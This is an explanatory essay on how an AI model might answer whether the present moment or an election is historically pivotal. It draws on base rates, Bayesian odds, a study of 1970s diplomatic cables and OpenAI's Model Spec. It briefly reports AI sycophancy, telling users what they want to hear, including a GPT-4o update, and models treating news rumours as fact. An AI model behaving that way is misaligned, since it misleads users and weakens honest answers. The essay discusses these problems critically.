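# How an AI model should answer when asked whether now is uniquely pivotal

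## What the question asks and how an answer can go wrong

People who use AI assistants (conversational programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models) sometimes ask them how important the present is. The question is much older than the software. Politicians, preachers and fundraisers have long had reasons to answer yes, and their listeners have had reasons to stop believing them. An assistant has to give some answer, though, and it gives one in private to a great many people, who word the question in different ways. Three typical versions:

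- "Everyone says this is the most important election of our lifetime. Is it actually, or do they say that every time?"
- "Is AI really different from electricity and the internet and all that, or is it hype?"
- "Do you think we're living through the moment that decides how everything turns out? Be honest."

Each looks like a yes-or-no question but contains at least four claims, and a sensible person could believe one and reject the others.

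| Claim | The election | AI | The present moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprecedented in some series | No earlier election here had so high a turnout | No earlier technology gained users so fast | No earlier generation could edit its own genes |
| Important to the user | The result decides whether the user keeps a residence permit | The user translates for a living | The user is deciding whether to have children |
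| Important to historians | Textbooks will give it a chapter | Historians will date a period from it | Historians will treat these years as a break |
| Decisive for the long-run future | Life centuries from now depends on who wins | Life centuries from now depends on how people introduce AI | What people do now settles the course of later centuries |

"Unprecedented" means without an earlier instance in a stated series. It is the weakest of the four claims and the easiest to check, but it is also cheap: with a free choice of series, anyone can make any election the first of something. "Pivotal" is stronger. A pivotal event has an unusually large effect on what happens afterwards, compared with other times or events, and no record of firsts can establish that. (The bottom right cell is close to what philosophers call the hinge of history, the claim that people now alive have more influence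 over the long-run future than people at any other time.)

The user's personal stake is a separate matter, and the user usually knows more about it than the assistant does. Someone whose residence permit depends on an election can be right that no other election in her lifetime has mattered more to her, even if historians later consider it minor.

An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If the model shows that the turnout is a record, the user may conclude that the election is decisive. If it explains that no election is likely to settle the course of the next thousand years, the woman with the residence permit may conclude that her worry was silly. So the model has to start by asking which claim the user means or by taking the claims one at a time.

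### From a base rate to a probability

Once the claim is clear, the natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often claims of that kind have come true, or events of that kind have happened, in the past. The reference class is the set of earlier cases used to calculate that rate. Specific evidence is the facts that set the present case apart from the reference class. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

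Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these in one line when one writes the probabilities as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 in 20 elections in some reference class proved pivotal (the numbers here are invented), so the prior odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that this election has a feature five times as common in pivotal elections as in ordinary ones. Multiplying the prior odds by five gives odds of 5 to 19, which is a probability of 5/24, or about 21%.

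Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 400 elections, 20 are pivotal and 380 are not. If the feature appears in half of the pivotal elections and a tenth of the rest, then 10 pivotal elections and 38 ordinary ones have it. So 10 of the 48 elections with the feature are pivotal, or about 21%.

The claim is still probably false, even though evidence that favours it five to one feels decisive. A claim that starts at 1 in 20 needs a ratio of 19 just to reach even odds. But its probability has roughly quadrupled, so someone who still quotes 5% is ignoring the evidence.

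The same arithmetic shows what is right and wrong in the reply that people always say this. Suppose commentators declare 95% of pivotal elections historic in advance, and 90% of ordinary ones. Their commentary then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which raises the probability that an election is pivotal from 5% to 5.3%. The commentary is therefore nearly worthless as evidence either for or against the claim. Discounting it returns the estimate to the base rate, which is not zero. Someone who gives only that reply has also ignored the specific evidence.

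Evidence can also be overcounted. A long list of alarming facts often repeats a few facts in different words. If two independent facts each have a ratio of five, their combined ratio is 25, which would raise the probability of the claim to about 57%. If the second is only another newspaper's report of the first, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 21%.

All of this rests on the 1 in 20, and that number depends on a choice. Here is the same fivefold evidence with three different priors:

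| Base rate in the chosen class | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | about 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | 5 to 19 | about 21% |
| 1 in 4 | 1 to 3 | 5 to 3 | about 63% |

To judge whether AI will be revolutionary, a sceptic might use the reference class of all products whose makers promised a revolution, few of which delivered one. An enthusiast might use steam power, electricity and a few others, a class put together after the fact because its members had changed the world. Neither class is a mistake in itself, but people who agree on every fact about AI can reach very different conclusions depending on which one they use. It helps to choose the class before looking at the answer it gives, and to try more than one. The choice matters little if the results agree, but if they differ, the model should tell the user.

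Narrowing the reference class can lead to counting the same fact twice. If someone moves from all elections to those with a contested result because this election has one, the contest has already raised the prior. Counting it again as specific evidence would be a mistake.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If an assistant gives a 21% probability to each of a hundred claims, about 21 of them should turn out true. Testing this requires many answers and knowledge of how the claims turned out. Checking whether a period is unprecedented may take an afternoon with the records, but checking whether it was pivotal takes decades and a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, on which historians may never agree. So a 21% probability that now is pivotal is best read as a check on one's reasoning. It is much less solid than a forecaster's 21% chance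 of rain, which the next day's weather helps to score.

### Credence and tone

Dismissiveness means giving the claim less credence than the evidence supports, or treating the user as foolish for asking. Amplification means giving the claim more credence than the evidence supports, or echoing and heightening the user's alarm or excitement. Each term covers an error about the world and an error in how the answer treats the user, and an answer often makes one without the other.

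An answer of "probably not, though the chance is well above the usual" fits the 21% estimate for the election. Prefacing it with a remark that every generation thinks itself special leaves the estimate unchanged but makes the user feel like a fool. Telling the user that this election will decide the century is amplification, even if the assistant explains it calmly and courteously, and a reviewer who checks only for excited language will miss it.

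An answer's estimate isn't perfectly separate from its tone, because most users come away with an impression rather than a number. If an answer puts the chance at one in five but twice calls the moment a historic crossroads, users will come away thinking the chance is much higher. A calmer tone can't correct a wrong estimate, though, so a developer who only trains an assistant to sound more level may get the same inflated estimate.

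Dismissing every such claim is also risky, though it can seem safe. If about a fifth of them are true, an assistant that always answers no will be right four times in five and will sound worldly, but it will miss every case where something really was happening.

### Where an assistant's answers come from

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote. Much of that text calls some event historic, and much of it mocks such claims, so the model can do either, depending partly on how the question is worded. Developers then train the model further to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly or prefer in comparisons. People often prefer agreement, so this step can produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that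 made OpenAI's GPT-4o "excessively sycophantic". A model also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it has no training data. This pushes it towards dismissiveness, because a real event after the cutoff looks just like a false rumour. Developers can supply newer information themselves. Willison (2026) reproduced a passage that Anthropic places before conversations with its model Claude, which says that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. Anthropic included the passage because these events came after the cutoff and it wants Claude to confirm them if a user asks. Web search can supply recent information on a wider range of events, but it also brings in headlines, which often use the word "historic" loosely.

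### What OpenAI asks of its models

Some developers publish the behaviour they are aiming for, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a long document of principles and example answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what current models do. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) found compliance rates from 72% to 89% across six of the company's models.

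The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the guidance around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under honesty and transparency, a model should be truthful about what it knows, what it has done and what it is unsure of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection on context explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to interpret what a person wants. That guidance applies directly when a model has to work out whether the user is asking about the nation or about her own permit.

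These statements are broad. The October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since replaced, is worded more exactly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar, so the older wording is still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants, if not to its present rules. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. That complaint is relevant here because questions about whether now is pivotal are difficult.

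OpenAI (2025) asked the assistant to describe the significant views on a contested topic fairly, give the strongest argument for each, and divide its attention according to how widely people accept them and how good the evidence is. It also warned against false neutrality where no real dispute exists. On the election question, an assistant following this guidance would not endorse one party's account of the stakes. It would not decline to discuss them either, because OpenAI treated refusal to discuss a polarizing topic as an agenda in itself.

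The rule on sycophancy was that, for objective questions, the factual part of an answer should not change with the user's phrasing. The assistant may acknowledge why someone holds a view, but it should not adopt the view just to agree. So a user who writes "this is the most important election ever, right?" and a user who writes "isn't this all hype?" should get the same facts and the same estimate.

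OpenAI wanted the assistant to express doubt whenever that doubt would or should influence what the user does. Its list of reasons for doubt included a knowledge cutoff, predictions of the future and historical counterfactuals, and all three apply to a claim that now is pivotal. OpenAI also ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking is a reason to split the question up, because an assistant can often be confident and right about whether the present is unprecedented while hedging about whether it is pivotal.

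By default, the assistant was to avoid percentages unless someone asked for numbers, and to express its doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". That suits conversation but conflicts with the odds calculation, because "it might be" can mean 5% or 60%, a range wide enough to include both dismissing a claim and amplifying it. The assistant can partly solve this by stating the base rate as a number, since a base rate counts past cases and doesn't measure the assistant's own doubt.

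OpenAI drew a similar distinction between credence and tone when it ranked its instructions. In its March 2026 account, it explained that a user can shift defaults of tone or style implicitly, just by writing in a certain manner, but can override truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction. An excited user may therefore get a livelier answer but should not get a higher probability. The 2025 version included examples of answers with the right content but the wrong tone. In one example, a user asks how two apps can agree on a secret key over an open network. All three sample answers name the correct method, but OpenAI faulted one for its dry tone and another for romanticised phrasing. Elsewhere in that document, it told the assistant to avoid dismissive language and hyperbole.

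OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes two other updates relevant to errors of credence. The October 2025 update added guidance on users who show signs of delusion or mania, under which the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. An August 2026 update clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "since this is the decisive moment in history, should I quit my job?"

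The 2025 sections on truth-seeking, accuracy and style contain no rule about claims of historical importance as such, and none of the five values of 2026 is about them, so an assistant has to build its answer from the general principles. The 2025 version did, however, contain such a claim. Under the heading "Be responsible", OpenAI described the assistant as "acutely aware of its unique role during this pivotal moment in history", and under another heading it asked for an optimism inspired by how consistently technology had created opportunity and abundance. Both passages, which were in the part of the document on style, lean towards particular answers to the questions about AI and the present moment, but OpenAI didn't argue for those answers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules in October 2026,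 and it may have removed the "pivotal moment" passage with them.

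## Can people tell at the time what will prove historic? The diplomatic cables study

The election example used invented numbers because nobody has a complete list of elections with the pivotal ones marked. Something close to such a list exists for American diplomacy in the 1970s, and researchers used it to compare what looked important at the time with what historians picked out decades later. They were testing a philosopher's argument that nobody, however well informed, can judge at the time which events will prove historic.

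### Danto's ideal chronicler

In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it all down. Danto held that even this complete record would be inadequate as history.

The sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, and a history of the period needs something like it, but nobody could have known it in 1618. The Chronicler would have a perfect account of the Defenestration of Prague, in which Protestant nobles threw imperial officials out of a castle window. He could not add that this started a war of thirty years, because the thirty years hadn't happened. Danto called statements like this narrative sentences. They refer to two events at different times but describe only the earlier one (van den Akker, *Knowledge and Narrative*, 2025). Another of Danto's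 examples is a man planting a prize-winning rose, which can only be described that way after the rose wins its prize.

Someone who calls an event a turning point is likewise making a claim about what came after it. *What did Danto show?*, a draft paper on the argument, distinguishes two reasons why complete knowledge of the present may not be enough. The later events may still be undecided, or people may lack a concept they need to describe what is in front of them. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, a person could know every detail of an incident and still be unable to describe it that way.

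Danto's argument rules out knowing an event's historical significance at the time, but not estimating it. Van den Akker makes the point with Danto's own book, which could not have been a classic in 1965, though there was plausibly some evidence then that it would become one. *What did Danto show?* accepts Danto's account of narrative sentences but rates its practical importance as negligible, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. Similarly, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is useful even though the forecaster doesn't know that it will rain. How good estimates of historical significance can be is an empirical question.

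### Two million cables

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, looked for that evidence in 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its embassies and consulates from 1973 to 1979. Most of the cables dealt with routine matters such as travel schedules and embassy social functions. These cables are essential to the test because counting how often people were wrong about what would matter requires a record of events that came to nothing. History books mostly leave those events out.

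The researchers gave each cable two labels, one of them for how important it had seemed at the time. They had no ratings from the diplomats, so they built an importance score from 22 metadata fields, such as how secret the cable was and who was supposed to read it. The descriptor "Cherokee", which marked cables that needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state, raised the score. Tags for administrative business lowered it. The researchers set the weights by hand after closely reading hundreds of cables.

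The other label was for how important the cable seemed later, based on whether State Department historians had included it in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. They compile this selection of documents decades after the events, and the law requires it to be thorough, accurate and reliable. They had included 1,723 of the cables, or about 1 in 1,130.

### Precision, recall and F1

A rule for identifying historic cables can pick too many or miss too many. Precision, the share of the rule's picks that the historians also selected, measures the first error. Recall, the share of the historians' selections that the rule picked, measures the second. A person who calls every event historic has perfect recall but very low precision. If they used the word only once in their life, for the moon landing, they would have perfect precision but almost no recall.

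F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is at most twice the lower of precision and recall, so a rule can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

Risi and colleagues calculated the best F1 achievable with any cut-off on the importance score, first for a balanced sample, with one ordinary cable for each selected one, and then for samples with more and more ordinary cables.

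| Ordinary cables per selected cable | Best F1 of the importance score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 1,132 (the full collection) | 0.05 |

Each cable's score is the same in every row, and only the number of ordinary cables changes. Suppose a balanced sample has 100 selected cables and 100 ordinary ones, and that 86 of the selected cables and 14 of the ordinary ones score above the cut-off. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.86. If the sample instead has 113,200 ordinary cables and the cut-off stays the same, about 15,850 of them score above it along with the same 86 selected cables, and precision drops to about half of one percent. A higher cut-off would exclude many of those ordinary cables, but it would also exclude many of the 86.

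Ordinary life is much more like the bottom row than the top one. The news doesn't pair each event that will become famous with one that will be forgotten. If a quiz did, and people had to say which was which, most would seem much better at predicting what will prove historic than they are.

In the full collection, historians were four percentage points more likely to choose the cables with the highest scores than those with the lowest. That difference is about 45 times the average cable's 0.09% chance of being chosen.

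### The 1979 test

The researchers also built a stronger predictor as a rough stand-in for the Ideal Chronicler. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that adds together many small sets of branching rules. Its thousands of features included the subject matter of each cable's text, sorted into 500 topics. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and the historians' choices from them, then tested it on the cables from 1979. This gave it a big advantage over diplomats of the time, who could not know which earlier cables historians would eventually publish.

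The 1979 test set had 321,654 cables, of which the historians had selected 168.

| | Importance score | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives (picked, and selected by historians) | 17 | 27 |
| False positives (picked, but not selected) | 753 | 173 |
| False negatives (selected, but not picked) | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 17/770 = 2.2% | 27/200 = 13.5% |
| Recall | 17/168 = 10% | 27/168 = 16% |

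Historians chose 168 of the 321,654 cables in this test set, or about 1 in 1,900 (0.052%). Cables that the importance score picked were about 42 times as likely as the average cable to be among the historians' choices, but 98% of the picked cables were not.

The odds calculation gives the same answer. The score picked 10.1% of the selected cables and 0.234% of the rest, so its likelihood ratio is about 43. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1,914 by 43 gives odds of 43 to 1,914, or a probability of 2.2%. The trained model's ratio of about 300 is very large compared with everyday evidence, but it raises the probability to only 13.5%. Evidence would need a ratio of about 1,900 to make a cable as likely as not to be historic.

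Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American for *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present" in this pattern. That fairly describes the 753 false positives, but it doesn't explain why the score also missed 151 of the 168 cables that the historians selected. A cable that the score missed had about a 1 in 2,100 chance of selection, compared with 1 in 1,900 for the average cable, so the absence of fuss at the time was almost no evidence that a cable was unimportant.

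The two methods also made different mistakes. The importance score's most confident errors were nearly all secret cables, often with the highest urgency markings, and the top two reported on sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The trained model relied more on subject matter. It put a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although the cable had no urgency marking and was sent to a wide range of readers. The two methods had only three correct picks in common.

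One of the trained model's worst misses was a short, unclassified administrative cable from a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It was the only one like it in the published volumes for the period, so the model had no similar examples to learn from. Scholars now see the cable as part of the history of gay rights. Its significance depends on what happened to gay rights afterwards and on historians coming to care about the subject, which is very close to Danto's point.

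### Big events are easier than single cables

The importance score did much better at the very top of its range. Of the ten highest-scoring cables, eight concerned the biggest events of those years, among them the Iranian Revolution, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. Risi and colleagues also point out that people hailed the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall as historic immediately and still do. These examples show that people can sometimes tell at the time what will prove historic, but not how often they are right, because the examples leave out events that people hailed and then forgot.

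Some evidence also suggests that traffic as a whole is a better guide to what will prove historic than any single message. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (Gao, Goetz and colleagues, 2017) studied the State Department's communications from 1973 to 1977. Officials had tagged each one by country and subject, and the researchers looked for bursts, periods when a tag's share of the traffic rose well above its usual level. Cables about Cyprus jumped in July 1974, when there was a coup, and cables about South Vietnam in April 1975, when Saigon fell. Cables about Finland showed no notable bursts. The dominant bursts corresponded well with events in standard reference works on the 1970s.

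This is encouraging, with some reservations. The tag for the United Nations General Assembly produced a burst every year because of the annual meeting, so a burst can also reflect a scheduled event. The usual level of traffic was calculated from the whole series, including months after the coup that no one could have observed at the time. Connelly also worked on both studies, which used overlapping records, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Still, it seems plausible that a thousand officials reporting on their current work would register a major event more reliably than any one of them could by trying to judge its historical importance.

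### How far to trust the 2.2%

Risi and colleagues treated each cable as a stand-in for an event, which probably makes both methods look worse than they were. A long negotiation might produce hundreds of cables, of which the historians would print only a few. If a method picked a different cable about the same negotiation, that would count as a false positive. The researchers checked all 173 of the trained model's false positives and found that 83 were about the same subjects as its correct picks. If those count as correct, the model's precision rises from 13.5% to 55%. They give no such count for the importance score, whose success rate for events could also be well above 2.2%.

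The historians' selection was also unfinished. According to the State Department's *Status of the Foreign Relations of the United States Series*, as it stood in December 2020, ten volumes for 1977 to 1980 were unpublished or had come out after *Predicting history* was finalized. One of the unpublished volumes covered the Iranian Revolution, which the editor of a volume on the hostage crisis that followed called "one of the twentieth century's most significant revolutions" in the State Department's *Preface* to that volume. So some 1979 cables about Iran may have counted as false positives only because their volume was still in declassification review. The low selection rate in the 1979 test set, about 1 in 1,900 against 1 in 1,130 for the whole collection, fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

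The finding that the importance score is usually wrong about single cables is fairly safe, even with volumes missing. For half of the score's picks to be right, 368 of its 753 false positives would have to appear in later volumes, which seems unlikely because it would more than triple the year's total of 168. It is much less clear whether the score is usually wrong about events.

A harder problem is that the labels measure, at best, what one group of historians considered important, and an event can be important to them without being decisive for the long-run future. The sociologist Emily Erikson, who had no part in the study, noted in Scientific American that inclusion depended on the subjective judgement of a few historians. Their subject was American foreign policy, and the hostage volume, for example, concentrates on decisions in Washington.

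The importance score is also imperfect, because it measures secrecy, urgency and rank. A diplomat who marked a cable urgent may only have meant that somebody needed to read it soon. Risi and colleagues mention that a web search finds the phrase "historic moment" more than 100 times a month, but they didn't test how such claims turn out. Applying their result to politicians and journalists is a reasonable analogy, though public speakers have more to gain from exaggerating than diplomats did when marking a cable.

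### Newer work with language models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the study, or a version that uses a language model instead of decision trees. A fair test would need a language model trained only on old text, because an ordinary one has already read about the Iranian Revolution. In the closest recent work, *Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?*, Watkins and Twist (2026) describe an experiment that used AI to help appraise 32,000 records from Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum. The AI was faster and more consistent than they had expected, up to a point, and they concluded that curators' knowledge of the context still matters.

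*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) examined how news articles affect language models' answers to forecasting questions. The models tended to give recent news too much weight relative to historical trends, and they often treated rumours as facts. One model switched from the right answer to the wrong one after reading headlines suggesting that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%. The questions were about near-term outcomes, not historic importance, but an assistant that searches the web before answering "is this historic?" will read the same kind of headlines.

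Memory can't replace a proper test either, because people who know an outcome tend to believe wrongly that they had guessed it. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this hindsight bias and proposes tournaments in which historians predict the contents of documents they haven't seen. Without predictions recorded in advance, a person's recollection that everyone knew at once in 1989 that events were historic is weak evidence that they did.

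### What an assistant can use

Suppose a user asks whether a peace agreement signed this morning is historic, as journalists are calling it in headlines. The headlines are weak evidence, like the commentary in the election example, because journalists use the word so freely. The importance score was far more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 43, because it picked only 770 of 321,654 cables. A signal that rarely flags an event deserves attention when it does, even though, across a large enough number of events, its flags will usually be wrong.

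The assistant should not quote the 2.2% as the chance that the agreement will prove historic. That number comes from a collection in which about 1 cable in 1,900 was a correct answer, and a signed peace agreement is more likely to prove historic from the start than a cable about travel schedules. If 1 in 20 such agreements proved historic, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 43 would raise the probability to about 69%. The headlines are much weaker evidence than that, so the assistant needs a base rate for peace agreements and some facts about this one.

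An AI model also can't use a lack of attention to reassure a user that something is minor. Nine in ten of the cables that historians later wanted had not stood out on the importance score.

A lower standard is often more useful. Scientific American reported that when the researchers tuned their model to miss as little as possible, it discarded 96% of the cables and kept 80% of the ones that historians had selected. Each remaining cable was then about 20 times as likely as average to be one of the historians' choices. Most still were not, but that matters little to an archivist who needs a shorter list to read. An assistant likewise needs much weaker evidence to say that an event is worth following than to call it historic.

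If an event's significance depends on what comes next, a good answer also names the later events that would settle it. For the peace agreement, the user could check in a few months whether both parliaments have ratified it and whether the troops left by the date in the text. She will then know more about the agreement's importance than anyone could have told her on the day.

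## Is this the most important election of our lifetime?

For more than two hundred years, politicians and newspapers have told American voters that the election in front of them is the most important of their lifetime. The earliest example in Bunk's *The Most Important Political Platitude of Our Lifetime (and Many Others)* is from October 1805. The Philadelphia *Aurora*, which wanted the governor of Pennsylvania voted out, told readers they faced "the most important election you have ever been called upon to attend", but the governor won. In 1923 a Tennessee newspaper used much the same words about a county vote on spending $200,000 to resurface the roads. The exact modern wording appears in 1936, at a rally for a governor of Michigan, who lost the election.

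History News Network's *Is This the Most Important Election in History?* reprints a list of such claims that the New York Times collected in 2004, and the Los Angeles Times' *The most overused superlative ever* (2004) has more. A selection:

| Year | Who made the claim | How important the election was supposed to be | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1813 | The *Pittsfield Sun*, about a slate of local candidates | The most important since the adoption of the Constitution | Bunk |
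| 1856 | Stephen Douglas, Democrat | The most important since 1800 | Los Angeles Times |
| 1864 | James Lane, campaigning for Lincoln | "never one so important as that now approaching" | History News Network |
| 1924 | Joseph Levenson, Republican | The most important since the Civil War | History News Network |
| 1976 | Gerald Ford, Republican | One of the most vital in American history | History News Network |
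| 1984 | Ronald Reagan, Republican | The most important in 50 years | History News Network |
| 1988 | Robert Byrd, Democrat | Perhaps the most important of the century | History News Network |
| 1992 | Bill Clinton, Democrat | The most important in a generation | History News Network |
| 2004 | John Kerry, Democrat | The most important of our lifetime | History News Network |

Politicians kept making this claim. In 2012 the Republican Newt Gingrich called that year's election the most important since 1860 (Armitage, 2026, *The Most Important Election of Our Lifetime?*). Six days before the 2024 election, Donald Trump told a crowd in Wisconsin that election day would be "the most important day in the history of our country" (Stein, 2024, *'It's existential' Harris and Trump predict same bleak fate if rival wins*). Trump also called the 2026 midterms, the congressional elections halfway through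 his term, the most important in US history. Democrats agreed (Malbon, 2026, *What is Donald Trump’s closing message to voters?*). Barack Obama had already written to Democratic donors that the year's state legislative races had "never been more important" (Raw Story, 2026, *'Never been more important'*).

Speakers often admit that people say this about every election, then say it anyway. Harris (2024) told supporters that "every four years, we say, 'This is the one'" and then said that this one was. John McCain called 2004 the most important election of our lifetime. *The Most Important Election in History*, in The American Scholar, records that two years later he remarked that politicians say such things every even-numbered year. So the admission isn't a sign that the speaker has weighed the matter more carefully than usual.

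The people who compiled these lists were looking for examples, so the lists show that somebody makes the claim at nearly every election, but not how many people chose not to make it. Readers learn something when a columnist who rarely uses the phrase does use it, but almost nothing when a candidate does.

### How many voters agree

YouGov (2020) asked 6,547 American adults in September 2020 whether that year's presidential election was the most important of their lifetime so far. Overall, 69% said it was and 14% said another election had been more important. Among both Republicans and Democrats, 76% said it was the most important.

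People over 55 agreed most often, at 82%. This is odd, because an election that is more important than every other since 1950 must also be more important than every other since 1990. If the claim is true for a grandmother, it is therefore true for her grandson, but it can be true for him without being true for her. Perhaps younger people were less interested or less sure, but long experience of elections clearly hadn't made the older respondents sceptical.

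Since 1996, Gallup has asked the related question of whether the election's outcome matters more to respondents than in previous years. Gallup (2020) found that 41% of registered voters said yes in 1996 and 47% in 2000. The figure jumped to 72% in 2004 and has been at least 70% since, reaching 77% in 2020. In all seven elections, supporters of the party that did not hold the White House were more likely to say yes, by 2 to 19 percentage points, so the answers partly reflect who is president.

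### The arithmetic of records

An election's importance here means how different things would have been if the other side had won. Nobody can measure that precisely, but calling an election the most important of our lifetime only requires ranking it against the others, and only one can rank first.

Take someone of about 60, who has lived through 15 presidential elections. If stakes have no trend, the most important of the 15 is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is the latest is 1 in 15, or 6.7%. The same reasoning works for each earlier election at the time it took place. The fourth had a 1 in 4 chance of being the most important so far, the second had a 1 in 2 chance, and the first held the title automatically. Adding these chances gives the average number of elections that will have held the title when they took place:

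1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 ≈ 3.3

So "the most important election of my lifetime" can be true several times in one life. Someone who said it at every election would be right about 3.3 times in 15. But most of those times come early, when there are few elections to compare. About 2.1 of them fall in the first four elections, when this person was a child or a teenager. The other 11 elections account for only about 1.2, so an adult who hears the claim at every election should expect it to be true roughly once by the age of 60.

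The more elections a person calls the most important, the less likely it is that every claim is true. According to the Los Angeles Times, Dick Cheney called the 2000 election the most important in at least 50 years, then said that 2004 might be the most important of his lifetime. If the importance of elections follows no trend, the first claim had a 1 in 13 chance of being true, because 2000 was the 13th presidential election since 1950. The second had a 1 in 16 chance, because 2004 was the 16th since Cheney's birth in 1941. The chance that both were true was about 1 in 208.

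Two qualifications matter to an assistant. First, a later election may turn out to be more important. If our 60-year-old lives to see 20 elections, the most important of the first 15 has a 15 in 20 chance of still ranking first at the end. (The words "so far" in YouGov's question avoid this problem.) Second, an election can rank first among 15 without being pivotal, if none of the 15 mattered much.

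### If the stakes are rising

The 1 in 15 figure assumes that elections aren't becoming more important over time, but people who believe the claim often think they are. Suppose each election gets some randomly numbered raffle tickets, and the election with the highest number is the most important. If every election gets the same number of tickets, the latest of 15 has a 1 in 15 chance. If each election gets more tickets than the one before, the latest one's chance of being the most important so far is its share of all the tickets handed out, which is more than 1 in 15.

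| Growth in tickets per election | Chance that the 15th is the most important so far | Average number of title-holders among the 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.7% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 12% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 33% | 6.3 |
| 100% | 50% | 8.3 |

An election's importance depends heavily on luck, so even if each election were twice as likely as the one before to be the most important of our lifetime, the latest would have only about an even chance. For the claim to be true every time, the stakes would have to rise at every election.

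Control of Washington may matter more than it used to, because the federal government does far more than it did a century ago and the parties in Congress vote much further apart than they did in the 1970s. The Gallup figures are weaker evidence of a steady trend than they seem, since 25 points of the 36-point rise came in one jump between 2000 and 2004.

There is also some evidence against a steep trend. The American Scholar argued in 2008 that no president since Franklin Roosevelt had fundamentally changed what the election of 1932 brought about. If so, none of the 18 elections from 1936 to 2004 was more important than all those before it. In the raffle, the chance of a run like that is 67% with no trend since 1789, about 18% with 10% growth, and roughly 1 in 1,500 with 50% growth. This relies on one writer's judgement of 18 elections, and a defender of Reagan would dispute it. Still, anyone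 who thinks the stakes have been rising fast needs to say which recent elections outranked 1932.

### What would set one election apart

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of five raises a starting probability of 1 in 15 to 26%, and one of 1 in 3, as in the 50% row, to 71%. Most of the disagreement between two well-informed people may therefore be about the trend, which they may never have discussed.

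The most direct evidence of an election's importance is the distance between the candidates' programmes. It is hard to find a wider gap than in 1860, when Abraham Lincoln's party wanted to stop slavery from spreading to new territories and seven states left the Union before he took office. In 1924, by contrast, Calvin Coolidge beat John W. Davis, and according to The American Scholar, the Jazz Age probably would not have gone very differently under Davis. Levenson called that election the most important since the Civil War, but hardly anyone remembers it now.

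An election's importance also depends on what the winner controls. A president whose party holds the Senate can appoint judges who serve for life, so an election when several court vacancies are expected can have effects for decades. A president facing a hostile Congress can do less. The Bulwark's *The Most Important Election of Our Lifetimes (Or Not)*, published during the 2020 campaign, rates the 2008 election as less significant than it had seemed, mainly because Republicans took the House in 2010 and blocked much of Obama's agenda.

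The Bulwark article counts an uncertain outcome as one of its three criteria of importance, along with the issues and the actual results. It puts 1984 among the least consequential elections because everyone knew that Reagan would win, although the table shows that Reagan had told voters it was among the most consequential. But Roosevelt won easily in 1932, and that election was still important. Closeness affects how likely one more vote or volunteer is to change the outcome, not how much the two possible outcomes differ. It should therefore matter a lot to a user who is deciding whether to spend October knocking on doors, and much less to one who wants to know what historians will think.

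Threats to later elections deserve the most weight if they are real, because voters can normally reverse a mistake four years later. Writing for the Lincoln Project, a group opposed to Trump, Timmer (2026) argued in *These 2026 Races Will Determine If We Have a Free and Fair* that people running for state office in 2026 would help decide whether the 2028 presidential election was fair. But most states elect such officials in midterm years, so the same is true of nearly every midterm, and the likelihood ratio is close to one. Setting 2026 apart would require evidence about particular candidates, such as a stated refusal to certify results or a plan to change who counts the votes, which an assistant can look for and the reader can check.

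People's alarm is a poor measure of how much an election matters. In a 2020 poll reported by The Washington Times (2020), 42% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats agreed that the country would never recover if their candidate lost. If both groups were right, the country would never recover whoever won, so the election mattered less than either group thought.

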